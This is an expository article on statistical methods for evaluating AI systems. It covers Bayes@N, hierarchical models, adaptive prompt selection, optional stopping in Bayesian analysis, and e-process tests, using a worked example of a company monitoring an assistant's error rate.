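Developers often run a model several times on each benchmark question because its answers vary. They commonly summarize the results with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing it with Bayes@N. To compute Bayes@N, developers run the model N times on each question, use the results to update a flat prior on that question's success rate, and average the posterior means over the benchmark. The method can also handle more than two outcomes, such as wrong, partly right and right, by using the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several categories.

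The researchers ran 11 models 80 times on problems from mathematics contests and counted how many runs it took before the ranking matched the final one and stopped changing. On the HMMT'25 problems this took 44.2 runs on average with Bayes@N and 69.5 with the best version of Pass@k. On BrUMO'25 the averages were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME'25 the Bayes@N ranking did not settle within 80 runs.

Bayes' rule explains little of how quickly Bayes@N's rankings converge. With a flat prior, a question with c correct answers in N attempts gets an estimate of (c + 1)/(N + 2), and Hariri and colleagues prove that Bayes@N therefore always ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy. The "final" ranking was also based on average accuracy, over all 80 runs, which gives Bayes@N an advantage. Their simulations partly avoid this problem because the true success rates are known, and Bayes@N converged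 faster there too. But Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which may reasonably matter to someone who can try a model eight times and check each answer.

The Bayesian calculation adds a measure of uncertainty. Two of the simulated models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs per question, Bayes@N ranked them correctly only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took 199 runs. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two credible intervals overlap. This rule is too strict, because two intervals can overlap even when the posterior for the difference shows that one model is very probably better. The paper gives a formula for that difference, which is a better guide than checking for overlap.

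Another simulation used results from an old version of each model as the prior for the new version. This improved the ranking when the new version had few runs. But when the old results were given the weight of many runs, the prior began to make the ranking worse as new data came in, because it kept the estimates too close to the old results.

All of this uncertainty is about a fixed set of questions, and running those questions more times can't show how a model would do on others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeds 48% of the time. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points if the 400 attempts are treated as independent, but 7.3 points after accounting for there being only 20 tasks.

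*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the same limit for code-writing models on 99 programming problems. The models solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so a second run mostly repeated the first result. For the typical model, even unlimited reruns would have reduced the variance of the overall score by a factor of only about 1.3.

### Sharing evidence between groups

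Suppose the company divides its 600 graded conversations among ten customer groups. The smallest group had 3 errors in 20 conversations, or 15%, and the largest had 6 in 200, or 3%. Estimating each group's error rate separately makes the smallest group look very bad because of three errors. Giving every group the overall rate of 3.5% would hide any real differences between them.

A *hierarchical model* is a compromise that treats the groups' error rates as draws from one shared distribution, estimates that distribution from all the data, and uses it as the prior for each group. Suppose the estimated distribution is Beta(3.5, 96.5), which means that group rates typically lie within about two percentage points of 3.5%. The estimate for the small group is then (3.5 + 3)/(100 + 20), or 5.4%. The estimate for the large group rises only from 3% to 3.2%, because that group has much more data.

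The more similar the groups' error rates seem, the narrower the shared distribution is and the closer the model pulls the small group's 15% to the average. With only ten groups, the company can't estimate well how much the rates vary, and a full Bayesian analysis would include that uncertainty. The adjustment also creates a risk for customers. If the small group really has an unusual problem, perhaps because only it uses a certain tool, the model will understate its error rate until more data arrive. So the company should treat the 5.4% as a reason to grade more of that group's conversations.

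*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) tested how much such sharing helps. It used 68,371 LLM responses that people had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. It estimated each group's average rating from a 10% sample, and these estimates could be checked against the true averages because every response had a rating. In the quarter of groups with the sparsest data, the 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide when each group's estimate used only its own ratings, and 7 points wide with a hierarchical model that also used an LLM judge's scores and features of the conversation, such as response length.

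In a second test, on 34 types of benchmark task, most of the gain over separate estimates came from adding data that predicted which types would be hard, such as how earlier models had done on them. A model that only pulled the estimates towards a common average barely improved on separate ones. The company may therefore gain little from grouping customers unless it also knows something relevant about each group, such as how often its members ask about medicines.

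Hierarchical models are also useful for extrapolating from a few attempts. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts at each task to estimate two measures of performance over 60 attempts, including the chance of succeeding every time. They fitted a shared Beta distribution, or a mixture of several, to the tasks' success rates. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they treated each task's observed success rate as its true one. That baseline is weak because it assumes that a task with five successes in five attempts will never fail. When each task had at least as many attempts as the measure required, direct counting was more accurate than the hierarchical model.

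The company can test whether to share evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without sharing across five tasks and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Based on this comparison, the researchers chose a model that shared evidence across tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill.

Public bodies have begun to promote these methods. The full NIST report behind the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses a related family of regression models to separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how hard each question is. At the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) introduced *HiBayES*, a framework for fitting hierarchical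 Bayesian models to evaluation results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such models with the cluster bootstrap, which accounts for grouped data by resampling whole groups. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the data available than the bootstrap estimates.

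### Choosing what to grade next

Because the posterior records how uncertain each estimate is, evaluators can also use it to choose which examples to label next. Ji and colleagues used it to find the class on which a classifier was least accurate. At each step they drew one plausible accuracy for every class from its posterior, then labelled another example from the class with the lowest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, concentrates on classes that appear inaccurate but still occasionally checks those with little data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it found the worst class after labelling 9.3% of the test images on average, against 96.9% with random selection and a flat prior. On DBpedia, a text collection with 14 classes, it did worse than random selection, needing 11.6% of the labels against 8.0%.

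Kher, Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to LLMs in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They estimated how many of a benchmark's prompts a system passes more often than some threshold, such as 90% of the time. Each prompt has its own Beta posterior, which gives a probability γ that its pass rate is below the threshold. The prompt contributes γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. This contribution is largest when γ is one half and close to zero when γ is near 0 or 1. Before each run, the algorithm calculates how much a pass or a failure on each prompt would reduce the variance, weights the two reductions by the current probability of each outcome, and picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction.

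For example, suppose the threshold is 50% and the priors are flat. A prompt that nobody has tried has γ = 0.5 and contributes 0.25 to the variance. One run would lower that to 0.1875 whatever the result, a reduction of 0.0625. A prompt that has passed all five of its runs contributes only about 0.015, and a sixth run would reduce that by about 0.0004 on average, so running the untried prompt is roughly 170 times as informative.

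The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks against a baseline that ran every prompt equally often. On two agentic benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and GAIA (questions that require web searches), the method needed 43–44% fewer runs to match the accuracy the baseline reached with its full budget. On MT-Bench, where a judge compared two models' answers, it needed over 50% fewer runs.

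On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse, the method saved almost nothing at the chosen threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly all of the requests nearly every time, so most prompts needed many runs to confirm a refusal rate above 95%, and choosing between them helped little. At thresholds of 80% or lower, a few refusals were enough to confirm that most prompts were above the threshold, and the method saved 54–84%.

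In one run on GAIA, the system answered 17 of 27 questions correctly. The posteriors showed, as a single run could not, that the most likely number it would get right more than 90% of the time was only 6.

The savings on the agentic tasks depend on what counts as the right answer. Kher and colleagues measured error as the distance from the posterior based on all their stored runs. By that standard, after an average of ten runs per prompt, the baseline's error was about three times as large as the new method's on both agentic benchmarks. They also compared both methods with a simple count of prompts whose observed pass rate was above the threshold, which involves no prior. By that standard, the baseline's error was only 2% larger on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. The count is noisy with 20 runs per prompt, so it's not clearly the better standard. Still, the result supports a narrower claim,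 that the method needs few runs to get close to the posterior its own model would give after all the runs.

The choice of prior also matters. With an average of two runs per prompt on JailbreakBench, switching between five ordinary-looking priors changed the average error by as much as 70 prompts out of 100. Two refusals aren't enough to show that a model refuses more than 95% of the time, so at that stage the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

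## Whether stopping early spoils a Bayesian result

After three weeks, the company put the probability of a breach at 98%. Suppose its evaluator had planned to check the results every week and stop as soon as that probability passed 95%. With the quarter-weight prior, Beta(2, 98), this rule means stopping if the running total of errors reaches 9 after one week, 14 after two or 19 after three. The totals were 7, 12 and 21, so the evaluator would have stopped after week 3 and reported 98%.

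A colleague who had decided in advance to grade 600 conversations and found the same 21 errors would also report 98%. But the evaluator had three chances to find that the assistant was performing badly, rather than one. Statisticians have argued since at least the 1950s about whether the extra chances make the evaluator's 98% less trustworthy.

### What repeated looks do to a significance test

In a significance test, the analyst first assumes that nothing is wrong, here that the error rate is exactly 2%. The analyst then calculates the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if that assumption is true. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant and raises the alarm. If the analyst looks at the data only once, the chance of a false alarm is therefore 5%.

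Each further look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when normally distributed measurements are tested again after every new batch. It is 8% with two looks, 11% with three, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty, and a false alarm is certain if the testing never stops.

These figures are lower than the 93% a year that comes from testing each week's conversations separately, because each running total includes all the earlier data and successive results therefore tend to agree. The false-positive rate rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as the looks continue. An evaluator who uses significance tests must therefore either fix the number of looks in advance or use a stricter threshold at each one.

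### Why the stopping rule cancels from Bayes' rule

Write x for all the results graded before the evaluator stopped, and θ for the error rate. Two things had to happen for the evaluator to end up with x. The conversations had to turn out that way, which has probability p(x | θ), and the evaluator had to continue after weeks 1 and 2 and stop after week 3. Call the probability of those choices, given the results seen so far, s(x). Then Bayes' rule gives

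posterior for θ = p(θ) p(x | θ) s(x) ÷ the sum of the same product over all possible rates

Since s(x) doesn't contain θ, it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number and cancels. It is 1 here, because the weekly rule required the evaluator to continue at totals of 7 and 12 and to stop at 21. The p-value has no such cancellation, because it adds up the probabilities of results that never happened, and the plan determines which results could have happened.

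For the cancellation to work, the decision to stop must depend only on data in the analysis. Suppose the evaluator stops because a support manager mentions that complaints have tripled. The stop carries information about the error rate that isn't in the 600 grades, so the analysis would have to include the complaints too.

The model also has to allow for changes over time. In the discussion under his blog post *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, the statistician Andrew Gelman says that an analyst can't ignore a data-dependent stopping rule otherwise. The weekly rule, for example, tends to stop just after a bad week. If the error rate fluctuates, the last week in the data will usually be worse than normal, but a model with a constant rate treats that week as typical.

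### Rouder's simulation

*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) uses simulations to test whether Bayesian odds keep their meaning when the researcher stops early. Rouder gave even starting odds to two hypotheses about an average, that the effect is zero and that it is 0.4 standard deviations. He then simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, each of 10 observations, and calculated the updated odds for every experiment.

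If the odds are accurate, then among experiments whose odds came out at about 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect, about 3.5 times as many should have had no effect as had one. In the simulation, 3,072 of them had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until it had 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1. The odds now clustered at the two stopping points, but the stated odds still matched the observed ones.

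If the odds start even, a data set that moves them to 10 to 1 is, by definition, ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The group of all such data sets has the same ratio. A stopping rule changes which data sets are in the group, but each one still has that ratio.

Rouder also stopped experiments as soon as the p-value fell below 5%, again with a maximum of 25 observations. When there was no effect, 11.5% of the experiments produced a significant result, over twice the nominal rate, while the Bayesian odds calculated from the same data remained accurate. He concluded that Bayesians may stop when they like, and quoted Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who wrote in a 1963 paper that a researcher may collect data until he "runs out of time, money, or patience". He still suggested announcing the stopping rule beforehand.

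In another version of the simulation, Rouder drew a new effect size for each experiment from the same bell curve that the analysis used as its prior, and the odds matched again. The later dispute is mostly about drawing the effect sizes from the prior.

### What happens at a fixed error rate

The match holds on average over effects drawn from the prior, but a real assistant has a single error rate that isn't drawn from a Beta(2, 98). *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) therefore examines whether the odds also match when the true value is fixed at something reasonable.

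One of de Heide and Grünwald's simulations used yes-or-no data, as the company does. It compared the hypothesis that men and women are equally likely to vote Democrat with the hypothesis that they differ, using a standard set of default priors. When there was no difference, half of each group voted Democrat; otherwise, the shares were always 45% of men and 55% of women. With 100 people of each sex, the stated odds roughly matched the observed ones without early stopping, but not with it. In a second set-up, with 25 people of each sex and shares of 65% and 75%, the stated odds were already off without early stopping and got worse with it. But when they drew the shares from the prior, as Rouder had done, the odds matched in both cases.

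The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether averaging over the prior describes anything real. De Heide and Grünwald argue that the answer depends on where the prior came from. The average is right for someone who sincerely believes the prior and would bet on it. Most analysts instead use a *default prior*, chosen because it is convenient or has good mathematical properties. De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into four types.

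"Type 0" priors apply to certain quantities that both hypotheses share, such as the unknown spread of the measurements when the question is about their average. With these priors, the odds match regardless of the true spread. "Type I" priors don't depend on the design of the study. With them, the odds match on average over the prior but can be wrong at a fixed effect size. "Type II" and "Type III" priors depend on the design or the stopping rule, so it may be unclear which prior to draw from when checking the match.

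The last problem can arise even with a single error rate. If the company fixes the number of conversations in advance, the Jeffreys prior, a common default, is Beta(0.5, 0.5). If it plans instead to grade until it finds the 21st error, the Jeffreys method gives a different prior. If either plan ends with 21 errors in 600 conversations, the posterior mean is 3.58% under the first and 3.50% under the second. The difference is trivial here, but the posterior depends on the stopping rule through the prior, even though the stopping rule cancels from Bayes' rule.

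The company's own prior avoids this because it came from the launch test and doesn't depend on how long grading lasts. It is still partly arbitrary, because nobody can show that a test conversation is worth exactly a quarter of a live one. De Heide and Grünwald report no Type 0 prior for an unknown rate, so the company can't switch to a default that would remove the need for this choice.

De Heide and Grünwald's standard also cannot always be met. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, every alarm is false, however the evaluator stops, and no method could give those alarms correct probabilities. They accept that requiring a match at every fixed value is too strict. Their more modest claim, that early stopping makes the conclusion more sensitive to the prior, is harder to dispute.

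Rouder disagreed again in a later reply, but he had already given the main answer in his 2014 paper. He argued that an analyst knows the data but not the truth, so it is a mistake to judge the method by assuming a particular truth. Readers of Gelman's post had the same argument. One objected that a real effect does not switch on and off at random between experiments. Another replied that the prior describes uncertainty about one fixed value and does not require that value to have been drawn at random.

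### Why error frequencies might matter anyway

Rouder was responding to two groups of psychologists who had reported that stopping rules can strongly influence Bayesian results. The two groups replied jointly in *Reply to Rouder (2014)* (Sanborn, Hills and colleagues, 2014). They conceded that the odds still correctly compare two models, and called an earlier statement to the contrary an overstatement. But they argued that people should still care how often a procedure produces strong evidence for something false.

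One of their reasons is the incentive researchers have to produce convincing results, which already leads many to stop collecting data when the results suit them. If everyone considered Bayesian methods safe under any stopping rule, researchers would look for the situations where strong evidence is easiest to get. Sanborn and colleagues name two: looking for evidence that there is no effect, and studying a population that is a mixture of the two hypotheses. A company that wants to report that its system passed is in the first situation, since it is looking for evidence that nothing is wrong.

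Stopping early is most dangerous when neither hypothesis is true. Rouder simulated a choice between a small positive effect and an equally small negative one when the real effect was zero. A researcher who collected data until the odds favoured the positive effect by 10 to 1, or until reaching 80 observations, was twice as likely to reach those odds as to end up with 10-to-1 odds against it. Rouder argued that the odds are worthless here because both models are badly wrong, and that the analyst is responsible for choosing better ones.

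The same can happen to the company if it considers only rates of 2% and 5%. When the true rate is about 3.3%, the data favour neither on average, so the odds drift up and down. An evaluator who waits for 20-to-1 odds in favour of either rate will eventually get them. Rouder is right that the solution is a better model. But an outsider who sees only the final odds can't tell that the model was bad, and the company can exploit it by choosing when to stop.

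### Two ways to count false alarms

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, point out that different authors mean different things when they write that Bayesian methods "handle" optional stopping. Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear whether the false alarm rate means the share of all alarms that are false or how often a system within its limit sets off an alarm.

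For the first count, suppose the company applies its weekly rule to many assistants whose true error rates follow Beta(2, 98). Every alarm comes with a posterior probability of at least 95%, so on average at most 5% of the alarms are false, however often the evaluator looks. Over three weeks, about 21% of the assistants would set off an alarm, and only about 2% of those alarms would be false. The share is below 5% because the error count often jumps well past the threshold.

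For the second count, take an assistant whose true rate is exactly at the 2% limit. It has a 2.0% chance of setting off an alarm in week 1, 4.3% by week 2 and 6.0% by week 3. If the evaluator keeps looking forever, an alarm is certain, as it is with the significance test, because the posterior never settles on either side of the limit. The probability of a breach keeps drifting up and down and eventually passes 95%.

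The two results are compatible because a smooth prior such as Beta(2, 98) gives no probability to a rate of exactly 2%, and little to rates very close to it. Assistants with rates slightly above the limit also set off alarms, and those alarms are correct.

But the 5% ceiling depends on the prior. Suppose developers stop improving an assistant once it just meets the limit, so that nine in ten assistants have a rate of exactly 2% and the rest have a rate of 4%. The company doesn't know this and keeps using Beta(2, 98). Over three weeks, an assistant at 4% sets off the alarm about 90% of the time. Since there are nine times as many assistants at 2%, about 38% of alarms are false, even though each has a stated probability of at least 95% of being correct.

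Most of the problem comes from the wrong prior, though the extra looks make it worse. If the company looked just once, at the end of week 3, about 27% of its alarms would still be false. This supports de Heide and Grünwald's modest claim, but it also means that fixing the sample size in advance would not solve the problem for a company with a badly wrong prior.

With enough past cases, the company can check its prior. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) recommends about 200 past experiments for estimating a prior from an organisation's earlier A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. It warns that an archive of only the successful experiments gives a misleading prior, however large the archive is. A company with one assistant has no suitable archive. Its 98% is a reasonable statement of belief if the prior is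 reasonable, but the company can't use it to promise that false alarms will be rare.

### Stopping on a Bayes factor

A different Bayesian stopping rule does limit false alarms. It uses the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. If the two hypotheses start at even odds, the Bayes factor equals the updated odds.

Schultzberg and Frånberg of Spotify simulated A/B tests of two identical versions, checking the results continuously for up to 5,000 observations per version. One rule used a flat prior and stopped when the probability that the new version was better passed 95%. It wrongly declared the new version better in 30.3% of tests. A one-sided significance test repeated at every look gave the same rate, because the two rules are algebraically the same with a flat prior. Stopping when the Bayes factor against "no difference"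 passed 20 produced false alarms in under 2% of tests.

The Bayes factor performs better because it treats "no difference" as a hypothesis in its own right. When that hypothesis is true, the evidence for it tends to build up as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Gronau give an example of this in *Preprint*, a blog post about stopping rules, and conclude that a researcher who waits for evidence against the true hypothesis will probably wait in vain.

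If a hypothesis that fixes a single value is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times the evaluator looks. This guarantee holds for any prior on the alternative, as long as the prior is a genuine probability distribution chosen in advance. A lower threshold gives a weaker guarantee, so stopping at a Bayes factor of 3 allows a false alarm rate of up to one third. De Heide and Grünwald also show that the guarantee does not extend to every default test. Among the common tests they list, a comparison of averages keeps its false alarm rate under early stopping, but a comparison of two unknown rates doesn't. E-processes, which are running evidence scores with a similar guarantee, cover more cases.

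The drawback of the Bayes factor rule is slower detection. When the new version really was better, the rule needed an average of about 500 observations per version to detect it, compared with 185 for the posterior rule. The company's three weeks of data show the same difference. Suppose the company compares an error rate of exactly 2% with higher rates, weighted by the part of its prior that lies above 2%. Finding 21 errors in 600 conversations then gives a Bayes factor of about 8. An evaluator who requires a Bayes factor of 20 would therefore still be grading conversations, even though the data have already passed the 95% posterior probability at which another evaluator would raise the alarm.

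Both evaluators have used Bayes' rule correctly, but they are answering different questions. The 98% compares rates above 2% with rates below it, while the Bayes factor compares rates above 2% with a rate of exactly 2%. A rate of 2% explains the data better than most lower rates do, so it is harder to rule out.

### Stopping on precision

The statistician John Kruschke proposed in 2015 that researchers stop collecting data when their estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) repeats and extends the simulations behind that proposal. Kazin tossed a simulated fair coin up to 1,500 times in each of 5,000 experiments. Any chance of heads between 45% and 55% counted as fair for practical purposes. Kazin rejected fairness if the 95% credible interval lay entirely outside that range, accepted it if the interval was entirely inside, and otherwise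 classed the experiment as inconclusive.

| Stopping rule | Reached a verdict | Wrongly rejected a fair coin | Median tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as there is a verdict, after at least 30 tosses | 98% | 6.3% | 521 |
| When the interval is at most 8 points wide | 38% | 0% | 599 |
| When both conditions hold | 98% | 0% | 627 |

Stopping at the first verdict looks worse when the coin is nearly unfair. With a 55% chance of heads, at the edge of the range that counts as fair, this rule wrongly rejected fairness about 30% of the time. Kruschke's rule made no false rejections with the fair coin but left 62% of the experiments without a verdict. Kazin therefore proposes stopping only when both rules' conditions are met, which removed nearly all the inconclusive results and took about 5% more tosses in the typical experiment.

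The zeros arise because the coin has had about 600 tosses by the time the interval is 8 points wide. To lie entirely above 55%, the interval would then have to be centred on at least 59%, more than four standard errors from the true value. A fixed minimum of 600 tosses would protect a fair coin nearly as well. Kazin similarly describes the combined rule as roughly the first-verdict rule with a larger minimum sample. The combined rule doesn't settle most cases at the edge either, since only 19% of the experiments with a 55% chance of heads reached a verdict.

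The idea needs some care when errors are rare. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of tosses for a coin that is close to fair, but with rare errors it also depends on how many the graders find. Suppose the company decides to stop when its interval is at most 2 percentage points wide. Kazin's planning formula gives about 1,120 conversations if the error rate is 3%, and about 750 if it is 2%. But if the graders find no errors in the first 200 conversations, the interval is already narrow enough and the company stops after one week. The evaluation then ends sooner when the results look good, which the rule was meant to prevent. Requiring a minimum number of conversations avoids this problem.

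A company that wants a verdict on the 2% limit must also decide how close to 2% is close enough. It might treat any rate from 1.5% to 2.5% as meeting the limit. Without such a margin, no amount of grading will settle whether an assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% meets it.

### Honest stopping and hidden results

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the analysis includes all the data collected up to the stop. The evaluator can check the results every week, stop early, or continue past the planned end, provided that every graded conversation stays in the total. Suppose the company dislikes the 98% probability of a breach, grades a fourth week, and finds only 1 error. The probability falls to about 90%. The company can properly report this figure as long as it reports all four weeks.

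Unlike stopping early, leaving out results can spoil a Bayesian result. If the company published only week 2, with its 5 errors in 200 conversations, the probability of a breach would be 61% instead of 98%. The stopping rule cancelled from Bayes' rule because the decision to stop depended only on data in the analysis, but the decision to publish only week 2 would depend on the missing data from weeks 1 and 3.

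Publishing only the best of several results can make the reported error rate much too low. Suppose an assistant's true error rate is 3%. A single batch of 200 conversations has about a 15% chance of containing 3 errors or fewer, an observed rate of 1.5% or less. If the company grades three batches and publishes the one with the fewest errors, the chance rises to 38%. A reader could correct for this if the company disclosed that there were three batches, because the probability of the best of three results is easy to calculate. Testing several versions of the assistant and reporting only the one that passed creates the same problem.

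Resetting the count is a less obvious way of hiding data. A team might decide after two bad weeks that the graders were still learning, and start again from week 3. That may be true, but the team would have been less likely to say so after two good weeks. If early grades are unreliable, the company should set the exclusion rule before it sees them.

Changing the prior after seeing the data works in much the same way. Under the engineer's confident prior, the probability of a breach is 78%, too low for an alarm. An engineer who held that view before release can fairly report 78%. But if the company switches to that prior because Beta(2, 98) gave 98%, it uses the same data both to choose the prior and to update it.

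An outsider can't tell from a posterior which of these things happened. To find out, an outsider needs records made at the time: the dated prior and stopping rule, and a log of every batch the company sent for grading, including those it later set aside.

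## Tests and intervals that hold at every look

The company raises the alarm when the probability of a breach passes 95%, but this rule can't keep false alarms rare for an assistant exactly at the 2% limit. An *e-process* can keep them rare no matter how often the evaluator looks or why they stop. It is a running score of the evidence against a claim, and is easiest to understand as a gambler's winnings.

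### A fair bet against the claim

In the game described by Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) in *E-values as statistical evidence*, a gambler starts with $1. Before each new result, they buy tickets whose payout depends on that result. The price must be fair, meaning that if the claim is true, a $1 ticket pays back at most $1 on average. The gambler puts all the money into each round, so the payouts multiply.

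To bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%, the gambler needs an alternative, such as 4%. Each ticket pays the probability of the result under the alternative divided by its probability at 2%. A conversation with a serious error therefore pays 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2, and a clean one pays 0.96 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 2%, the average payout is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 ÷ 0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

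If the true rate is 1%, the average payout is about 0.99 and the gambler slowly loses money. The gambler can't expect a profit at any rate within the claim, so a large fortune is evidence that the claim is false.

In formal terms, an e-process is a score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time if the claim is true. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the results so far. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits how often the score can mislead. For any error level α, if the claim is true,

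probability that the score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α = 5%, the score must reach 20. To see why, suppose the gambler quits at $20. If the chance of reaching $20 were above 1 in 20, the gambler's average final wealth would be above $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The inequality covers the highest value the score ever takes, so it holds whether the evaluator looks after every conversation or once a year.

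### The score after three weeks

The next table gives the score for the company's three weeks of data against three alternatives, and for a bet that splits the starting dollar equally among them.

| | Errors so far | Against 3% | Against 4% | Against 6% | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 7 in 200 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| Week 2 | 12 in 400 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Week 3 | 21 in 600 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 0.35 | 9.1 |

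With the 4% alternative, each of the 21 errors doubles the money and each of the 579 clean conversations shrinks it by about 2%, which leaves $13.70. This is below the $20 needed for an alarm, although the posterior probability of a breach is 98%. One more error in week 3 would have brought the total to $28 and raised the alarm.

The score is more conservative than the posterior because it has to limit false alarms even for an assistant whose rate is exactly 2%, the hardest rate within the claim to rule out. A score of 20 means that an assistant within its limit would have had at most a 5% chance of ever scoring so high, not that a breach is 95% probable.

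### Choosing what to bet on

The 6% column shows the effect of choosing a poor alternative. Graders found errors in 3.5% of conversations, well above the limit, yet the gambler who bet on 6% lost about two thirds of the money. That bet triples the money at each error but loses about 4% on each clean conversation. In the long run it makes money only if the true rate is above about 3.7%, whereas the 4% bet makes money at any rate above about 2.9%.

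The final score of 0.35 is evidence for 2% over 6%, but it is only weak support for the claim itself. Chugg and colleagues point out that a low score may only reflect timid betting. For example, a gambler who buys $1 tickets that always pay back exactly $1 will finish with $1 no matter how false the claim is.

A good alternative also makes detection faster. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, give a formula for the expected number of observations when the alternative is correct:

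expected number ≈ log(1/α) ÷ average growth in the log of the score per observation

If the assistant's true rate is 4% and the company bets on 4%, the test takes about 380 conversations, or roughly two weeks of grading. If the company bets on the wrong rate, the test may never end. In one simulation, a coin came up heads 55% of the time, and the test bet on 80% against the claim that the coin was fair. The score fell steadily and never reached 20 in any of 500 runs of 300 tosses.

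Nobody knows the true rate in advance, so the gambler usually spreads the starting money over several alternatives. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) calls this the method of mixtures. The weights describe how the gambler splits the money. They look like a prior but don't have to match anyone's beliefs. With an equal split over three alternatives, the gambler always has at least a third of the money that betting everything on the best one would have produced.

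The company can't instead run three separate bets and report whichever did best. Polson and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two gamblers who each start with $1, one betting it all on heads and the other on tails. After one toss, the larger fortune is always $2, whereas a fair bet of $1 should return $1 on average.

Choosing the alternative after seeing the data is a subtler form of the same mistake. The rate that best fits the company's 600 conversations is 3.5%, and a bet on it would have ended with a score of 16.8, higher than any in the table. But nobody could have known to choose that rate in advance. Polson and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments with a fair coin, stopping each one when the score reached 20 or after 500 tosses. The ordinary likelihood ratio, with 65% heads as a fixed alternative, wrongly rejected fairness in 4.2% of experiments. When they refitted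 the alternative to the same tosses it was scored on, this rose to 22.5%.

The gambler may still learn from the past, as long as they place each bet before seeing its result. The company could bet on 4% in week 1, 3.0% in week 2 and 2.8% in week 3, its posterior means at the start of those weeks. The score would still be a valid e-process, and it would end at 10.6, nearly as high as with the best fixed bets in the table.

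### When a Bayes factor is an e-process

A mixture of bets against a single rate is a Bayes factor, because it compares the average probability of the data under the alternatives with their probability under that rate. The company's Bayes factor of about 8 against a rate of exactly 2% was such a mixture, with bets spread over all higher rates. None of those bets is expected to gain if the assistant's true rate is 2% or lower, so neither is their average. The Bayes factor is therefore an e-process for the whole claim that the rate is at most 2%.

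The Bayes factor changes if it also averages over the rates the claim allows. Suppose the company compares all rates above 2% with all rates up to 2%, weighting both groups by its Beta(2, 98) prior. The probability of a breach rose from 41% to 98.4%, so this Bayes factor is about 92, far above 20. But a high value is easier to reach this way, because the comparison now includes rates such as 0.5%, at which 21 errors would be almost impossible.

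This goes wrong because, as Polson and colleagues explain, the expected value of this kind of Bayes factor is 1 if the true rate is drawn from the prior, but can be higher at a particular rate within the claim. Here that rate is 2%. With the company's prior, a Bayes factor of 20 corresponds to a 93% posterior probability of a breach, and an assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% is sure to reach that eventually.

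Chugg and colleagues explain the limit on a valid score for a range of rates by imagining one gambler betting against each rate, all using the same data. The score can be no higher than the winnings of the gambler who has won least. If the gamblers all spread their bets over the same alternatives, and the observed error rate is above 2%, that gambler is the one betting against 2%. Averaging over the claim's rates lets the other gamblers' larger winnings raise the score above this limit.

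### A confidence sequence

Besides a verdict on the 2% limit, the company will want a range for the error rate. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval applies only at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate. The tutorial slides *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)* (Ramdas, 2025) show how to build one from bets. A separate gambler bets against each possible error rate, and the interval at any time contains every rate whose gambler has not yet reached $20. The true rate is excluded only if the gambler betting against it reaches $20, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

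The company can do this with the Beta curves it already has. Suppose every gambler spreads the starting dollar over the possible rates according to the Beta(2, 98) prior. By Bayes' rule, the gambler playing against a rate θ then has

prior density at θ ÷ posterior density at θ

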